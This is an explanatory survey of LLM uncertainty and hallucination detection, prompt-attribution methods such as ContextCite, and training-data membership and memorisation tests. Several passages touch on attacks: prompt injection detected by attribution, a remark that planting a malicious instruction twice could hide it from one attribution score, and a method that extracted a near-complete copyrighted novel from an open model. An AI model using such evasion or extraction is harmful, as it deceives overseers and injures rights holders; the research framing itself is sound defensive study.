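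GURI transfers between models better than LOS-Net. Goldshtein and colleagues tested all 18 transfers of a detector from one open model to another, keeping the dataset the same. GURI beat the simple scores in 17 of them, and LOS-Net did so in seven. In five cases, the transferred GURI detector also beat a LOS-Net detector trained on the new model.

Moving a detector to a different set of questions is harder. GURI kept some of its lead over LOS-Net when moved between HotpotQA and TriviaQA, where the models answered from memory. But in transfers to or from Natural Questions, where the models also received a source text, both detectors averaged an AUROC of 0.53, close to guessing. When the model changed as well, neither detector beat the simple scores on average, even between HotpotQA and TriviaQA.

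HALT's results on mathematics and logic look more encouraging, because its training set contained neither. However, Shapiro and colleagues chose the final version and its threshold using mathematics and logic examples from other datasets. HALT's training set was also more varied than a single question-answering benchmark, which may have helped.

### Long chains of reasoning

Some methods use the token probabilities in a model's chains of reasoning to choose between its attempts at a question. In 2025, Fu, Wang and colleagues proposed DeepConf, which generates many chains of reasoning for one question, discards those whose token probabilities indicate low confidence, and takes a vote among the rest.

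Suppose ten chains produce four votes for the correct answer, A, and six for B. If the five least confident chains are four that chose B and one that chose A, discarding them leaves a three-to-two majority for A. This method only requires the bad chains to have lower probabilities on average.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Probability Is Not Enough* that token probabilities are much better at this kind of ranking than at giving a trustworthy percentage chance that an answer is correct. They tested eight open models on four sets of mathematics problems. Three standard scores for the whole chain, including the average token probability, had average AUROCs of about 0.73 but expected calibration errors between 0.33 and 0.42. This is compatible with DeepConf, which needs only the ranking.

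An AUROC of 0.73 doesn't guarantee that filtering will work, though. Chains for hard problems may have lower scores than chains for easy ones. That would raise the AUROC over a whole benchmark without helping DeepConf, which compares chains for the same problem.

The calibration errors allow a comparison between methods, but they probably don't describe calibration on the original benchmarks. On the MATH-500 benchmark, one model solved 76% of the problems, but its average token probability had a calibration error of 0.45. At that accuracy, an overconfident score can have a calibration error of at most 0.24. Li, Liu and colleagues computed the errors on repeated subsamples, and the figures suggest that about half the answers in each subsample were right.

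Their study began with an earlier method that selects the tokens most relevant to the answer and multiplies their probabilities. Replacing all those probabilities with the same constant generally improved calibration. The product had mostly reflected how many tokens the method selected, since every extra factor below one lowers it.

The method therefore has a second, smaller model read the same chain and counts the tokens where the two models' next-token distributions differ strongly. Confidence starts at 0.95 and falls by 0.09 for each such token, to a minimum of 0.05, so a chain with three of them gets 0.68. The average calibration error was 0.13, and the AUROC was 0.75.

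Despite the paper's title, probabilities still helped, since combining the count with the average token probability raised the AUROC to 0.81 with a similar calibration error. Both versions need the full distribution at each position, which a top-20 list doesn't provide.

If a model returns only text, two other open models can read its chains instead. This worked less well for ranking. With DeepSeek-V3.2 on four mathematics competitions, the count had an average AUROC of 0.67, compared with 0.84 for the confidence the model stated in words or figures. Raising the stated confidence to a power that depended on the count kept the AUROC at 0.84 and cut the calibration error from 0.40 to 0.07. But asking DeepSeek to state its confidence while it solved the problem lowered its accuracy from 58% to 52%.

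### Text, probabilities or hidden states

Most of these papers use different models, questions and labels, so their scores are hard to compare. In *OpenHalDet*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran 16 detectors on the same answers to 17 datasets, which cover question answering, summarisation, mathematics, programming and software tool use. They used GPT-4o mini to label the answers and excluded refusals. Detectors that needed repeated samples all received the same five.

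The table shows a selection. Each AUROC is an average over the datasets, calculated from the paper's results for each type of task.

| Detector | What it uses | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | Text | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| SelfCheckGPT | Text, five samples | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Semantic entropy | Probabilities, five samples | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
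| Perplexity | Probabilities | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| P(True) | Probabilities | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| CCS | Hidden states | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| MIND | Hidden states | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| SAPLMA | Hidden states | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.73 |

(The semantic entropy figures for Qwen3 leave out the tool-use dataset, which has no result. The SelfCheckGPT row is the version that checks whether the samples contradict the answer.)

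Perplexity and P(True) beat stated confidence on every model and needed far less computation than methods that require five extra answers. They beat SelfCheckGPT less consistently, and on Llama 3.2 3B it scored slightly higher than both. The average AUROC across all detectors of each kind and all four models was 0.64 for text and 0.66 for both probabilities and hidden states.

Detectors with the same access performed very differently, which those averages don't show. SAPLMA, a classifier trained on hidden states from labelled answers, beat every probability-based detector in the table on all four models. CCS, which also reads hidden states but uses no labels, was among the worst. It looks for a direction in those states that distinguishes a statement from its opposite.

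Training may explain part of SAPLMA's lead. OpenHalDet didn't include any probability-based detectors that learn from examples, such as LOS-Net, HALT or GURI. On other benchmarks, training raised the AUROC of probability-based detectors by more than 0.1. OpenHalDet therefore shows that trained hidden-state detectors beat untrained probability scores, but not how much of the difference comes from access to the hidden states.

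The average for text-only methods may also be too low, because the benchmark tested only a few simple ones. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) compared 24 such methods. None was consistently best, but methods that weighed several candidate answers against each other generally did well, as did combinations of different signals. A user without log-probabilities therefore has better options than asking the model for a single confidence percentage.

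The type of task often matters more than the type of access. Perplexity had an AUROC of 0.83 for Llama 3.1 8B's use of software tools but only 0.51 for Llama 3.2 3B's answers to university-level science problems. No detector exceeded 0.70 on summarisation for any of the four models. A good summary can take many forms, so an improbable sentence isn't necessarily false. Semantic entropy performed close to chance on school mathematics for both Llama models, perhaps because long solutions can be hard to group by meaning even when they reach the same result.

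### Confident, consistent errors

Some wrong answers can have the same probabilities as correct ones. Suppose a model has learned that the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened in 1923, the year work on it began. It answers "1923" with probability 0.98, and repeated samples nearly always agree. The log-likelihood is −0.02, and the semantic entropy is 0.10 if all the other answers share one meaning. A correct answer to another question could have the same probabilities. Perplexity, entropy and semantic entropy depend only on the model's output distribution, so they must give both answers the same score, however many samples the user draws.

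Cui, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the Black-box LLM Uncertainty with Distribution-Aligned Adversarial Distillation*, list this among the main weaknesses of methods based on repeated sampling. The limit also applies to reasoning. *An Information–Theoretic Model of Abduction for Detecting Hallucinations in Explanations* points out that a low-entropy continuation can still be a bad explanation. If most of a model's reasoning chains make the same mistake with high confidence, a filter like DeepConf's may remove the few correct chains and increase the wrong answer's share of the vote.

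Cui and colleagues suggest that raw logits could help detect wrong answers. They argue that a low overall level of logits shows that the model has little evidence for any option, even if one option gets nearly all the probability. Softmax discards that level, so for closed models they train a small open model to imitate the answers and read its logits instead. They report an average improvement of 18.2% in AUROC over the strongest text-only methods. However, their argument is incomplete, because the usual training loss also depends only on the probabilities after softmax and so does not directly tie the level of the logits to how much evidence the model has.

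A trained detector can catch some confident errors if its training data contain similar ones. GURI, for instance, might learn that a model often gets the opening dates of bridges wrong. It would get this information from the labels rather than the probabilities, and the transfer tests suggest that such information doesn't carry over well to new kinds of question.

A second model can also help, as in the method that counts disagreements. If the second model has learned the right date, it will give "1923" a low probability where the first model is almost certain. But models often learn from the same websites and books, so both may have the same false belief, and comparing them won't reveal the error.

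## Ablation experiments: tracing an answer to parts of the prompt

Token probabilities can be as high for a wrong answer as for a correct one, but a user who gave the model documents can also check which passages the answer depended on. If a chatbot says that a museum closes at 9 pm on Fridays, it might have taken that time from the museum's website, from an old review or from its training. To find out, researchers use ablation, which means removing part of the prompt and measuring how much less probable the answer becomes.

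### Deleting one sentence at a time

The simplest version, leave-one-out attribution, keeps the answer *y* fixed and deletes one sentence at a time. The effect of sentence *i* is the drop in the answer's log-probability:

$$\text{effect}_i = \log P(y \mid \text{full prompt}) - \log P(y \mid \text{prompt without sentence } i)$$

If deleting a sentence cuts the answer's probability from 0.90 to 0.01, the effect is 4.5. Measuring this requires forced scoring.

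Leave-one-out fails when a prompt repeats itself. Suppose the prompt contains three sentences:

- A: "The museum closes at 9 pm on Fridays."
- B: "On Fridays, visitors can stay until 9 pm."
- C: "The museum is open every day."

The table gives made-up probabilities for the answer "9 pm".

| Sentences kept | Probability | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| C with A, B or both | 0.90 | −0.105 |
| A, B or both, without C | 0.81 | −0.211 |
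| C only | 0.010 | −4.605 |
| None | 0.009 | −4.711 |

Deleting only A or only B has no effect because the other sentence still gives the closing time. Deleting C has an effect of 0.105. Leave-one-out therefore ranks C first, although C is the only sentence that doesn't mention the closing time.

The opposite error occurs when the answer depends on two sentences together, such as "The café closes at 7 pm" and "The museum closes two hours after the café". Deleting either sentence leaves too little information to work out the answer, so each gets full credit and the effects add up to about twice the true total.

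### Shapley values and random deletions

Shapley values, which come from game theory, correct both errors. The user starts with an empty prompt, adds the sentences one at a time, and credits each with the rise in log-probability when it arrives. A sentence's Shapley value is its average credit over every possible order. If *v*(*S*) is the answer's log-probability with only the sentences in *S*, and there are *n* sentences in total, this gives:

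$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

In the museum example, A comes before B in half the orders and gets 4.5 each time, and it gets 0 in the other half. A and B therefore get 2.25 each, and C gets 0.105. The three values add up to 4.605, the whole difference between the full prompt and the empty one.

Exact Shapley values require a score for every subset of sentences. Thirty sentences have more than a billion subsets, so researchers have to estimate the values for long prompts.

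One alternative is to delete sentences at random, each with probability ½, and compare the average log-probability with and without a given sentence. When A is missing, B is also missing half the time, so A again gets 2.25. The two methods give different results when a prompt repeats a fact more than twice. With ten copies, each has a Shapley value of 0.45. Under random deletion, each gets only 0.009, because a copy affects the log-probability only when the other nine are deleted.

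*Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports a related failure in systems where several models work together. Leave-one-out cut one model's credit from 3.0 to zero, even though no other model duplicated its work.

In *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*, Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026) argue that repeated passages shouldn't share credit, because sharing makes it look as if several independent sources supported an answer. Their score, RISE, measures the information that a passage provides about the output beyond what the rest of the prompt provides. In their view, if two people give the same directions to a café, the first should get the credit and the second almost none.

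However, their formula doesn't do this. They prove that it gives exact duplicates a score of zero each. In the museum example, if A and B always carried the same fact, C would get all the credit, just as with leave-one-out. An attacker could hide a malicious instruction from such a score by planting it twice. Sengupta and colleagues also claim that adding a redundant passage leaves the other scores unchanged, but their own result on duplicates contradicts this, since copying a passage reduces the original's score to zero.

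### ContextCite

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, turned random deletion into a practical method for long prompts. It splits the supplied documents into sentences, deletes each with probability ½, and scores the original answer with whatever is left. After repeating this, typically 32 times, it fits a linear model that predicts the answer's log-odds from the sentences present:

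$$\min_{w,\,b}\;\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Bigl(\log\frac{p_i}{1-p_i} - b - \sum_j w_j v_{ij}\Bigr)^2 + \lambda\sum_j |w_j|$$

Here *n* is the number of shortened prompts, *p*ᵢ is the answer's probability given the *i*-th prompt, and *v*ᵢⱼ is 1 if that prompt included sentence *j* and 0 if not. The weight *w*ⱼ is the score of sentence *j*. Log-odds suit a linear model better than probabilities because they have no upper or lower limit.

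The last term penalises large weights and sets most of them to zero. In one of the paper's examples, there are 98 sentences but only 32 measurements, which could not determine the weights without this penalty. The penalty makes sense if an answer depends on only a few sentences, which was usually true in tests on news summaries and questions about Wikipedia articles. In theory, the number of deletions needed grows in proportion to the number of sentences that matter, but only with the logarithm of the total number of sentences.

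Cohen-Wang and colleagues used two tests of faithfulness, meaning how well the scores reflect what the model depended on. In the first, they deleted the highest-scoring sentences and measured how far the answer's log-probability fell. In the second, they deleted random sets of sentences, added up the scores of those that remained each time, and checked whether higher totals went with higher probabilities for the answer.

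With 32 deletions, ContextCite matched or beat all the alternatives on two open models and three datasets. One alternative was leave-one-out, which needs one run per sentence, or about 166 for an average Wikipedia article in the tests. Leave-one-out directly measures which single sentence matters most, so ContextCite can only beat it at finding larger groups of important sentences. Using the model's attention weights, which control how much each token draws on earlier ones, worked nearly as well as ContextCite on Llama 3 8B but poorly on Phi-3-mini.

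More deletions can still improve attribution. In a citation test reported in *SelfCite* (2025), ContextCite's average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 64.3 with 32 deletions to 68.9 with 256.

The scores also helped detect wrong answers. Llama 3 8B was better at judging whether its own answer was correct when given only the top-scoring passages than when given all the documents. If those passages don't support the answer, the model may have misread them.

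In another test, attackers had hidden instructions in documents, a technique called prompt injection. ContextCite ranked the hidden instruction as the most influential sentence more than 95% of the time, although some test sets had only about 20 examples. One of the misses was probably a correct attribution. The attack was meant to stop Phi-3-mini from summarising an article about Tupper Lake, New York, but ContextCite ranked a sentence about a protester who set himself on fire highest. Phi-3-mini refused to discuss that topic even without the attack.

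ContextCite takes about 32 times as much computation as generating the answer, although the runs can happen in parallel and one set of deletions covers every statement in the answer. It also requires forced scoring, which OpenAI's API doesn't offer.

Its linear model can fail when many sentences repeat the same fact, as in the example with ten copies. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest setting aside a few random deletions to check its predictions. They also point out that the method can miss indirect dependence. If an answer reads "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old", the age follows from the first sentence. Deleting the birth year from the document may barely change the age's probability, because that sentence stays in place during scoring. A passage can also get a low score if the model had already learned the fact in training. Tracing the fact to a particular training text is a separate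 problem.

### Faster methods with deeper access

*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) introduces AT2, a method that avoids repeating the deletions for every answer. A model has many sets of attention weights, called heads, and some are much better guides to influence than others. AT2 learns how much to rely on each head by predicting the effects of deletions on 2,000 training examples. This training takes 64,000 runs of the model, as many as ContextCite would need for 2,000 answers. Each attribution then takes less than half as long as a single run and is about as accurate as one from a method that uses many deletions. AT2 can also trace a final answer to sentences in the model's chain of thought.

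*Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm that estimates every leave-one-out effect with a number of runs that doesn't grow with the length of the prompt. For an error of about ε, it needs on the order of √log(1/ε)/ε runs, though each run takes more computation than ordinary scoring. The paper also proves that no algorithm with the same kind of access can reduce the number of runs by more than a constant factor. The algorithm's guarantee assumes that the answer's score changes smoothly as tokens gradually fade out of the prompt, and the paper's experiments on Llama 3.2 1B were compatible with this assumption.

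The algorithm reduces the computation leave-one-out needs but doesn't fix its problem with repetition. In the museum example, it would correctly estimate that removing A or B alone has no effect. This method and AT2 also require white-box access, so they don't help a user who can only get log-probabilities.

### Auditing an agent's choices

An answer can be correct and still depend on information that the model should have ignored. In their study of models choosing actions, described earlier, Liao and colleagues labelled each piece of information in their 450 tasks by whether the model was allowed to base a particular choice on it. In one task, a customer authorised two bags, but the prompt also contained an outdated preference for four. Qwen3-4B chose two with the full prompt, four after the researchers deleted the customer's current instruction, and two again after they also deleted the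 old preference.

Deleting only the old preference from the full prompt would probably have changed nothing, so leave-one-out would have missed this dependence. The same pattern appeared in 2.4% of 12,120 comparisons across four open models. The tasks were designed to include conflicting information, so the rate in ordinary use could be quite different.

Another experiment added the same sentence to the prompt with its source labelled either trusted or untrusted. A sentence that supported the wrong choice lowered the log-odds of the right one by 2.08 when its source was labelled trusted and by 1.10 when it was labelled untrusted. The models therefore gave untrusted information less weight but didn't ignore it. Telling them which sources could determine a choice reduced the error rate in the untrusted case from 14.9% to 9.5%.

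Shapley values weren't always the better predictor of the model's behaviour. After deleting a piece of valid information, Liao and colleagues tried to predict whether also deleting the unauthorised information would change the model's choice. A measure based on Shapley values had an AUROC of 0.81, while the size of the change in score had 0.85. Combining them gave 0.87. Shapley values average over many shortened prompts, most of which are unlike the one the agent received, so it makes sense to measure a particular deletion directly when predicting its effect.

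On GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, the researchers had to use the simpler test mentioned earlier. They asked whether the prompt supported each of 120 proposed choices, and compared the log-probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the first token, with and without the unauthorised information. In the open-model audit, half of these choices had scored high for dependence on such information and half had scored low.

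On GPT-4o mini, the deletion shifted the gap between "yes" and "no" by 3.69 for the high-scoring choices and 2.98 for the low-scoring ones. On GPT-4o, the shifts were 1.41 and 1.45. The yes/no question may be too crude a substitute, or GPT-4o may depend on different information than the open models do. The test can't distinguish these explanations.

### Measuring sensitivity from text alone

A user without log-probabilities can compare samples of text. *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) describes one version, called distribution-based sensitivity analysis. It replaces a token in the prompt with similar tokens and samples several answers to the original prompt and to each changed one. A separate model turns each answer into a vector, with similar vectors for similar meanings. If answers to a changed prompt differ from the original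 answers more than the original answers differ from each other, the token matters.

In one illustration, answers to a request for legal advice depended on the person's name, which could be a sign of bias. Rauba and colleagues rely on illustrations like this and on tests of their design choices rather than comparisons with other methods, so it's hard to tell how often the method finds the right tokens. They also average p-values across replacements, but the average isn't a p-value, so a result below 0.05 doesn't indicate statistical significance in the usual sense.

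Sampling also takes far more runs than forced scoring. With five replacements per token and 20 answers per prompt, a 100-token prompt requires about 10,000 answers. Small changes take even more answers per prompt to detect. If deleting a sentence lowers an answer's probability from 0.99 to 0.95, forced scoring measures the drop in two runs, while sampling takes about 140 answers from each prompt for the difference to reach two standard errors.

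Replacement can reveal dependence on repeated facts, which deletion can miss. Changing "9 pm" to "8 pm" in sentence A makes it contradict sentence B, and the model's answers may then split between the two times. A user with forced scoring could make the same replacement and measure the split with less computation.

### Unnatural prompts and hidden mechanisms

Deleting a sentence can change the meaning of the text around it. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give this example: "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." Without the middle sentence, "he" refers to John. An answer that Charlie visits San Francisco would become less probable partly because the deletion changed the meaning of the last sentence. Randomly deleting half of a document causes many such changes in meaning, and the unnatural text that results may also affect the model's output.

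Liao and colleagues checked for this on 90 choices by replacing information with placeholders instead of deleting it. The average share of influence that they traced to unauthorised information hardly changed (35.3% compared with 35.8%), but the shares for individual choices differed by 7.4 percentage points on average. Averages over many cases are therefore more reliable than the explanation of any single answer.

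The usual faithfulness tests can't detect this problem because they delete sentences in the same way as the methods they evaluate. A method could perfectly predict the effect of every deletion and still give different scores if the user replaced sentences instead. A user who needs to explain one important answer should try both.

Even a natural-looking change to the prompt shows only that the answer depends on a sentence, not how the model used it. Suppose a prompt says only that the museum's café closes at 9 pm, and the model, asked when the museum closes, also answers 9 pm. It might have confused the café with the museum, copied the only time in the prompt, or inferred that the whole building closes together. In all three cases, deleting the sentence would make the answer much less probable. Adding "The café stays open after the museum closes" might reveal the inference, because a model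 that had made it should change its answer. The addition would be less useful for distinguishing confusion from copying, since the model could still answer 9 pm in either case.

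## Membership tests: was a text in the training data?

Membership inference is the attempt to work out from a model's outputs whether a given text was in its training data. Users can't test this by deletion, as they can with parts of a prompt, because they can't remove a training document and train the model again. Publishers use membership inference to look for unlicensed copies of their books in training data, and evaluators use it to check whether a test's questions were there too.

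Pretraining adjusts a model's weights so that it tends to give each training text a higher probability than it did before. But a model also gives a high probability to any text that is easy to predict. "Thank you for your patience" appears on many websites, so a model would give it a high probability even in a letter that was not in its training data. A useful test has to separate these two causes of high probability.

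### Four ways to score a text

Suppose a model has trained on a children's story that contains the sentence "The heron wore a monocle". A second model, the reference, has had similar training but without the story. The probabilities are made up:

| Token | Probability, tested model | Log-probability | Probability, reference | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.30 | −1.20 | 0.30 | −1.20 |
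| heron | 0.05 | −3.00 | 0.01 | −4.61 |
| wore | 0.20 | −1.61 | 0.02 | −3.91 |
| a | 0.80 | −0.22 | 0.70 | −0.36 |
| monocle | 0.30 | −1.20 | 0.01 | −4.61 |

The **loss test** classes a text as a member of the training data if its average negative log-probability, or loss, is below a threshold. The loss here is 1.45. If "Thank you for your patience" has a loss of 0.50, the test ranks it as more likely to be a member, whether or not the model trained on that letter.

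**Comparison with a reference model** corrects for this. The heron sentence has a loss of 2.94 under the reference model, 1.49 higher than under the tested model. The polite phrase would have about the same loss under both models.

**Min-K%** averages the log-probabilities of only the least probable K% of tokens. An unfamiliar text usually contains a few very surprising words, and training on it makes them less surprising. With K = 40, the score is −2.30, the average for "heron" and "wore". Under the reference, the two least probable tokens average −4.61.

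**Min-K%++** first adjusts each token's log-probability for the alternatives at that position:

$$s_t = \frac{\log p_t - \mu_t}{\sigma_t}$$

Here *μ*ₜ and *σ*ₜ are the mean and standard deviation of the log-probabilities of all possible tokens, weighted by their probabilities. The score is the average of the lowest K% of the text's token values. If the model gives "heron" a probability of 0.05 and spreads the rest over many animals, with a mean log-probability of −4 and a standard deviation of 1.5, "heron" gets 0.67. If it gives the remaining 0.95 to "fox" instead, "heron" gets −4.4.

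The loss test and Min-K% need forced scoring that returns one log-probability per token. The reference comparison needs the same, plus a suitable second model. Min-K%++ needs the full next-token distribution or its mean and standard deviation, as Niu, Ge and Huang note in *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* (2026). OpenAI's API supports none of these four tests because it lacks forced scoring.

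### Benchmarks that a text classifier can beat

To measure how well these tests work, researchers need some texts they know were in the training data and some they know were not. Most developers don't publish their training data, so researchers have often used old texts as members and texts published after the model was trained as non-members. WikiMIA, for example, takes its members from Wikipedia pages about events before 2017 and its non-members from pages about events after the start of 2023.

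The two groups therefore differ in more than membership. In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) built classifiers that never query the model. Some look for dates, and others for words more common in one group. On eight benchmarks, these blind classifiers beat the best published result from a test that used the model. The table shows five of these benchmarks.

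| Benchmark | Measure | Best published test | Blind classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | Members found at 5% false positives | 43% | 95% |
| BookMIA | AUROC | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Temporal Wiki | AUROC | 0.796 | 0.799 |
| Gutenberg | Members found at 1% false positives | 19% | 55% |
| arXiv, one month apart | Members found at 1% false positives | 2.5% | 2.7% |

(AUROC is now the chance that a random member scores higher than a random non-member.)

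Narrowing the gap in time helped but didn't remove the problem. Research papers posted to the site arXiv in March 2023 were about 25 times as likely as those from February to contain one of two telltale terms. One was "GPT-4", which OpenAI released in March.

Many of the blind classifiers learned from labelled examples of both groups, which the published tests often lacked, and some of the margins are tiny. But the argument doesn't depend on which scores higher, because a blind classifier should do no better than guessing on a fair benchmark. If it does much better, a high score on that benchmark can't show whether a test detects training data or just picks out older text.

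According to Das and colleagues, *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) found the same problem in WikiMIA, and some tests stopped working once the researchers removed the difference in dates.

### Random splits and a stronger attack

These failures could mean that the tests were too weak or that the models retained too little trace of each text. To investigate this, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues trained more than 4,000 models, with 10 million to 1 billion weights each, for *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025). They trained each model on a random half of a pool of web text, so members and non-members differed only by chance.

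They used an attack called LiRA, which compares the tested model with many reference models, about half of which trained on the text in question. If ℓ is the tested model's loss on text *x*, the score is:

$$\Lambda(x) = \frac{P(\ell \mid x \text{ in the training data})}{P(\ell \mid x \text{ not in the training data})}$$

Suppose reference models trained on a text have losses near 2.9 on it, and those not trained on it have losses near 3.1. A loss of 2.92 from the target model then suggests that the text was in its training data, even if that loss would be unusually high for most other texts.

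With 128 reference models, LiRA did only modestly better than guessing. Its AUROC ranged from 0.55 to 0.70 on models trained once on the amount of text considered optimal for their size. Doubling the number of reference models barely improved this. Repeating the training text made more difference. The AUROC rose from 0.62 to 0.74 when a model trained twice on half as much text, and it reached 0.80 for another model after ten passes.

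LiRA's results for individual texts were also unstable. For many texts in the training data, it had close to a 50% chance of identifying them correctly, so retraining the model with the data in a different order could reverse the result.

No outsider could train 128 copies of a commercial model, and simpler tests are unlikely to beat these figures under the same conditions. But the largest model in the study was tiny by current standards, and Hayes and colleagues found that larger models were more vulnerable when the amount of training text was fixed. Their limit may therefore not apply to the largest commercial models.

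### Auditing documents and collections

A long document offers more evidence than a short extract, and a collection offers more still. Niu and colleagues divide each document into chunks and calculate several scores for each, including perplexity and versions of Min-K%. A classifier trained on documents of known membership combines the scores. They then combine the results for the chunks so that a few striking passages can outweigh many uninformative ones. LOS-Net, the detector of wrong answers described earlier, has also been used to detect training data.

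To control false positives, they compare each document's score with those of *n* documents that were definitely not in the training data:

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of these documents that score at least as high}}{n + 1}$$

A document that outscores all 99 comparison documents gets a p-value of 0.01.

When an auditor tests many documents, a large share of those flagged can be non-members even if the test's false-positive rate is low. Suppose 100 of 1,000 papers are members, and a test finds 16% of members at a false-positive rate of 1%. It would flag 16 members and 9 non-members, so more than a third of the flags would be wrong. Niu and colleagues therefore use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of wrong flags, here to 10%. It sorts the p-values of the *m* documents from smallest to largest and flags the first *r*, where *r* is the largest rank at which the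 p-value is at most 0.1 × *r*/*m*. With 100 documents, it would flag at least 20 if the 20th p-value was 0.02. Even if all 100 were non-members, only about two would be expected to have p-values that low, which is 10% of 20.

A separate test checks whether a whole collection's scores differ from those of known non-members. The last two columns below refer to collections of 30 to 100 documents in which half were members.

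| Texts and model | Training on the texts | AUROC | Collections detected | Members identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv papers, Pythia-6.9B | Pretraining | 0.76 | About 75–100% | Under 10% |
| Synthetic web text, Pythia-2.8B | Fine-tuning, ten passes | 0.85 | 97–100% | Under a third |
| Medical questions and answers, Llama 3.2 3B | Fine-tuning, two passes | 0.97 | 100% | About 75% |

On the arXiv papers, perplexity alone had an AUROC of 0.53 and Min-K% 0.54, so combining the evidence helped considerably. Even then, an auditor could often tell that a collection contained training data but could identify only a few of the papers used in training. That might be enough for a publisher to justify an investigation, but it usually wouldn't tell the author of a single paper whether that paper was used.

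The guarantees depend on exchangeability, which means roughly that the comparison documents must be like the non-members under investigation. The arXiv experiment used papers that the creators of the training dataset had held out, which is a reasonable match. In the medical experiment, changing the mix of short and long answers among the comparison documents raised the share of false accusations above 10% in one setting. The collection test is also sensitive to such mismatches because it detects any difference in scores, whatever the cause.

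Niu and colleagues also tested their method on BookTection, which uses books published by 2021 as members and books from 2023 as non-members. Das and colleagues left this benchmark out of their study because they expected it to have the same flaw as BookMIA. If they are right, good results on BookTection are weak evidence that a method detects membership.

### An audit that needs only text

Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Tells*, look for contamination without log-probabilities. They ask a model to predict a word in a document, then ask again after adding extracts from similar documents in the same dataset. The extracts usually help with unfamiliar text, but they help less with memorised text and can disrupt a correct prediction. The score is the share of changed predictions that went from right to wrong. In a patent text that one model had trained on, the extracts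 corrected 2 predictions and spoiled 11, for a score of 0.85. In a patent text from 2025, they corrected 10 and spoiled 1, for a score of 0.09.

The audit checks up to 16 positions in each of 100 documents and takes at most 3,200 requests per dataset. Lau and colleagues tested it on 11 open models, setting each model's threshold using only results from the other models. The audit detected 116 of 129 datasets that were in the training data and wrongly flagged 9 of 179 that were not.

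But most of the unseen datasets were newer than the seen ones, and a blind classifier had an AUROC of 0.72. In a fairer test, the researchers fine-tuned models on randomly chosen datasets. The table gives the AUROC for whole datasets in both tests. CoDeC, an earlier method, also measures the effect of added context but uses log-probabilities. The zlib score adjusts the loss for how well a standard program compresses the text.

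| Method | Access | Original test | Random assignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lau and colleagues | Text | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| CoDeC | Log-probabilities | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Min-K% | Log-probabilities | 0.60 | 0.88 |
| Loss | Log-probabilities | 0.59 | 0.85 |
| zlib | Log-probabilities | 0.76 | 0.55 |

The loss test and Min-K% probably improved because fine-tuning on a few datasets leaves a stronger trace than pretraining on a huge mixture. The zlib score fell almost to chance, which suggests that it had partly relied on differences between the datasets. With random assignment, CoDeC did clearly better than the text-only audit, so log-probabilities still added information beyond the text itself.

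Another experiment used a dataset of maths problems and one of programming problems, which a blind classifier could tell apart perfectly. The audit's AUROC was close to 0.5 when a model had trained on both datasets or neither, and about 0.95 when it had trained on only one. The score therefore depended on which datasets the model had trained on, rather than on their subject matter.

Results on commercial models were inconclusive. Kimi K2.6 and two DeepSeek models scored about the same on datasets they had probably seen as on material from 2026. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 usually replied as assistants instead of continuing the document, and Lau and colleagues don't treat those scores as evidence of contamination.

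### Memorised passages

A model can train on a text without becoming able to reproduce it. Hayes and colleagues took the 1,000 texts that LiRA ranked as the most likely members for one model, of which 713 were members. They measured how likely the model was to continue each text correctly. An attacker would need about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of extracting even the easiest member.

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, measured memorisation directly. They gave a model 50 tokens from a book and used forced scoring to get the probability that it would write the next 50 exactly, which is the product of those 50 tokens' probabilities. They counted a passage as memorised if this probability was at least 0.1%, which requires an average probability of about 87% per token. They repeated the calculation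 every ten characters through the book, adjusting for a sampling setting that allows only the 40 most likely tokens.

They applied this to 200 books and 14 open-weight models. Most models had memorised little or nothing of most books, with some striking exceptions. The table shows, for each probability threshold, how much of a book lies in passages that reach it.

| Model | Book | At least 1% | At least 10% | At least 50% |
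|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 91% | 75% | 43% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 25% | 15% | 4% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

All three models had trained on Books3, a collection that contains both novels. A perfect membership test would therefore give the same result in every row.

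Each passage counted in these figures needs its own 50-token prompt from the book, so the figures don't show that a user could get 43% of the novel in one reply. In a separate test, Cooper and colleagues started from "Mr. and Mrs. D" and got Llama 3.1 70B to generate a nearly exact copy of the whole novel. They used a search for highly probable text instead of random sampling, and inserted the chapter headings where the model would otherwise have stopped.

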